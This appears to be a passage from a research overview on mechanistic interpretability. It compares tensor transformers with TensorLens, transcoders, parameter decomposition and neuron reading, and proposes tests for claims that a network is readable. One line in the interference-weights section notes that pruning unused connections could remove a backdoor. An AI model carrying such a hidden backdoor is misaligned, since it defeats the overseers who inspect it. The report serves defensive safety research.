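Dooms and colleagues get closer to an explanation by using Gram matrices to simplify a single network. Their algorithm first works upwards through the layers, rewriting each one so that its outputs are perpendicular and of equal length, and passing any leftover scaling to the next layer. It then works downwards and calculates a Gram matrix for each connection between layers. The matrix's eigenvalues measure how much each direction contributes to the final output. Finally, the algorithm removes the directions that contribute least.

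The algorithm was applied to a three-layer bilinear classifier trained on SVHN. The table gives the effective number of dimensions at each connection, first for each layer separately and then for the whole network.

| Connection | Each layer alone | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Into layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Into layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Into layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Out of layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

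A layer can produce many strong directions that later layers ignore, so analysing one layer at a time makes the network look much more complicated than it is. Dooms and colleagues removed about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss.

The first two layers were almost linear, since about 90% of the size of their interaction matrices came from products with the constant 1. Dooms and colleagues therefore traced the last layer's eigenvectors back through the earlier layers as if they were linear, and obtained recognisable images of digits.

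This is the best published example of reading a whole bilinear stack, but depth added little to the network's accuracy. A one-layer version reached 83.8% and the three-layer version 85.4%. A language model relies much more on depth, and Dooms and colleagues expect deeper networks to have complex interactions across layers that are harder to interpret.

Width is also a problem, because the computation grows with the fourth power of the width and the memory with the third. A width of 4,096 would require storing about 69 billion numbers, or 275 GB at 32 bits each.

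### Why tractable networks remain hard to understand

Riggs, who trained the 500-million-parameter tensor transformers, reported in 2026 being unable to interpret even a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 Small. Riggs tried to reverse-engineer a language task and some toy algorithmic tasks, and found this very hard despite the mathematical tools available.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had a similar experience in 2022 but never published the work. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that Greenblatt studied how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He expanded the prediction into terms for single words, pairs of words, triples and so on. Greenblatt says the method worked better on "polynomial language models", which makes his experience more relevant to tensor transformers than it would be if Redwood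 had used ordinary networks, as Riggs assumed.

The expansion quickly became too large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 single-token terms, about 1.25 billion pairs and about 20 trillion triples, before counting positions. Greenblatt remembers fifth-order terms as very hard to compute efficiently.

The terms he could examine didn't give a short explanation either. He found many small heuristics, corrections to them, and further corrections, and describes the result as "just a huge mess". The only obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics was to train another model. The length of the explanation matters more than the amount of computation needed, because a faster computer wouldn't make the explanation shorter.

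A third difficulty is that some weights seem to do nothing useful. Superposition forces features into overlapping directions, which creates connections between unrelated features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls these connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two features that never occur together can still have a large weight between them, so an analyst who reads only the weights may describe a mechanism that the model never uses. Replacing softmax and φ with polynomials doesn't prevent this. Discarding every connection that the model never uses on ordinary text isn't safe, because a backdoor would be one of them.

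One reply from defenders of tensor networks is that nobody needs to list the terms. Riggs agrees that expanding a tensor transformer in Redwood's way would fail because the number of terms grows exponentially, but Gram matrices avoid the expansion. This solves the computing problem, though someone still has to explain what a similarity score or a list of important directions means.

Another reply is that Redwood may have used the wrong units, and might have needed fewer terms if it had built them from well-chosen features instead of words. Greenblatt is also unsure that his approach used the right level of abstraction. The SVHN results support this reply, since a network that looked complicated layer by layer became simple when described in a better set of directions. But those results come from an image classifier, and a language model's choice between "is" and "was" may depend on hundreds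 of small effects whatever units are used.

Riggs also argues that tensor networks are useful even when researchers fail to interpret them. A researcher who can't solve a task on the easier architecture probably won't solve it on a harder one, and can at least study the failure with exact tools. This is a good reason to use small tensor networks for research, but not to replace a deployed model's architecture.

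Tarasov and colleagues found only a few, very recent works that analyse multilinear structure in language models, so the lack of success so far may be partly because few people have tried.

### Methods that keep the original architecture

Developers who don't want to change their architecture can use other methods, which have improved quickly in 2026. Training a tensor transformer is worth the cost only if it has enough advantages over these methods.

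In *TensorLens*, Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) write an entire ordinary transformer as one linear map for a given input. They run the model on that input and fix its attention patterns, its normalisation divisors and the factor φ(z)/z at each hidden entry. Multiplying the resulting matrices gives a tensor that connects every entry of every input vector to every entry of every output vector. For 128 tokens with 768 entries each, the tensor has 9.7 billion numbers, so Atad and colleagues usually reduce it to one number for each pair of tokens.

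TensorLens tests its estimates of token importance by masking the most important tokens first and measuring how much the model's final vectors change. On BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, TensorLens scored 0.158, while every earlier method scored below 0.09. The results were less clear for models that generate text from left to right. The experiments covered models of up to one billion parameters.

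TensorLens's map reproduces the output exactly for the input it was built from, but it can be wrong for nearby inputs. For example, a squared ReLU with input z = 3 outputs 9, so TensorLens treats the activation as multiplication by 3. At z = 3.1, multiplying by 3 gives 9.3, but the true output is 9.61.

Atad and colleagues prove an upper limit on this error. For a change ε in the input, the limit is the size of the linear map times the size of ε, plus the size of the actual change in the model's output. This limit is weak because predicting that the output won't change has an error equal to the second part alone.

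Transcoders offer more general descriptions, because the same sparse features apply to many inputs. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) uses them to replace the attention calculations as well as the MLPs in GPT-2, with about 10 to 20 active features per token for the queries and keys. Using transcoders doesn't require retraining the model, but the transcoders themselves have to be trained on data. Their output only approximates the original layer's, and they may compute it differently.

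Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and a small remainder. They train a second network to predict how important each piece is on each token. During training, they shrink the pieces it predicts are unimportant, sometimes at random and sometimes in the combination that does the most damage, and penalise any change in the model's output. guydar points out that a SwiGLU layer already resembles such a decomposition, since its sigmoid scales each hidden entry of a bilinear layer by a number between 0 and 1.

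Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer GELU transformer with 67 million parameters. The method found about 10,000 active pieces in the model, of which 205 mattered on an average token. The last column of the table gives the share of the original pretraining compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent pretraining compute |
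|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The 205 pieces therefore explain a model that is noticeably worse than the original. The 0.23 increase in loss is also larger than the 0.05 increase from converting TinyLlama's MLPs, although the models differ and nobody has to deploy the decomposed version.

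Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method with transcoders by using each to replace all four MLPs. Their method gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when they trained both for the same objective.

The simplest option is to study the model's neurons, the hidden entries of its MLPs. Researchers had mostly given up on this because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that they misread the early evidence and that most neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that SwiGLU neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable.

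*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron's effect is the same. In the paper's samples, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

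If these findings hold up, they weaken the case for changing the architecture, because the gated MLPs in deployed models may already have readable parts. But the evidence comes from particular text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that the choice of prompts matters because interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations.

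The same post cites Tigges and colleagues' finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raises the loss by 2.9%. This may be a large increase, since it would correspond to about 70% more pretraining compute on the scaling curve used earlier for squared ReLU, though that curve comes from a different model.

| Approach | What it gives up compared with exact weight-based analysis | Training needed |
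|---|---|---|
| Tensor transformer | Nothing | A new model, with about 4% more batches in Riggs's test |
| TensorLens | Applies to one input at a time | None |
| Transcoders | Approximate, and learned from data | Transcoders for each layer |
| Parameter decomposition | Approximate once it drops the unimportant pieces | A decomposition of the finished model |
| Reading neurons | Covers only the text that researchers test | None |

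### Tests for a claim that a network is readable

A good explanation should predict what the network does on inputs that its author hasn't seen. The author should write the explanation down before someone else chooses the inputs, which should include rare and hostile ones. The way of choosing which behaviour to explain should also make cherry-picking hard. Greenblatt studied the choice between "is" and "was" because it has a relatively large effect on the loss, not because it looked easy to explain. He warns that a researcher can find a real mechanism that accounts for only a small part of a behaviour, so the score should include the share of the effect that the explanation covers.

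The test must also include inputs on which a feature should be inactive. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, and an explanation of it flags 90% of the active tokens and 1% of the others. Only about 8% of the flagged tokens are then active.

A second test is to edit the model using its weights alone. In a bilinear layer, an analyst can cancel an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ by adding one hidden entry that computes (v·x)². For every input, this entry subtracts exactly λ(v·x)² from the layer's output along the output direction r and changes nothing in perpendicular directions. The harder part of the test is to predict, before running the model, how the edit will change the text that the whole model produces and which behaviours will stay the same.

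Pearce and colleagues built adversarial masks from the weights, and the masks passed a similar test for images. Bushnaq and colleagues edited their language model by hand to change how it predicts emotions, and call the edit a proof of concept. The edit used pieces they had found by training on text, so it shows that the pieces are useful but not that the weights alone are enough.

The strictest test of an explanation is to prove a limit on whatever it leaves out. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Filan and Gross, a researcher in software verification, discuss grading an explanation by the proof it makes possible. A better explanation allows a shorter proof of a tighter limit.

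Dooms and colleagues prove that the relative error in the coefficients of their simplified L-layer networks stays below ε if each connection loses at most a share ε²/(2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1) of its Gram matrix's squared size. For an error of 10%, the allowed share is about 0.07% with three layers and about one part in a trillion with 32.

A small error in the coefficients can still cause a large error in the output. In the worst case, the output error is the coefficient error times the input's length raised to the power of the polynomial's degree. For an input of length 16 and a polynomial of degree 8, this multiplies the coefficient error by about 4 billion. Dooms and colleagues leave deriving a limit on the loss to future work.

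When a proof is out of reach, a researcher can search for the worst case instead. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose full or partial removal would change the model's predictions most. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, so some combinations of these pieces did matter. They argue that a good decomposition needn't resist every such attack. Reports of results like this should include the length of the search, because a short search can miss failures that a longer one would find.
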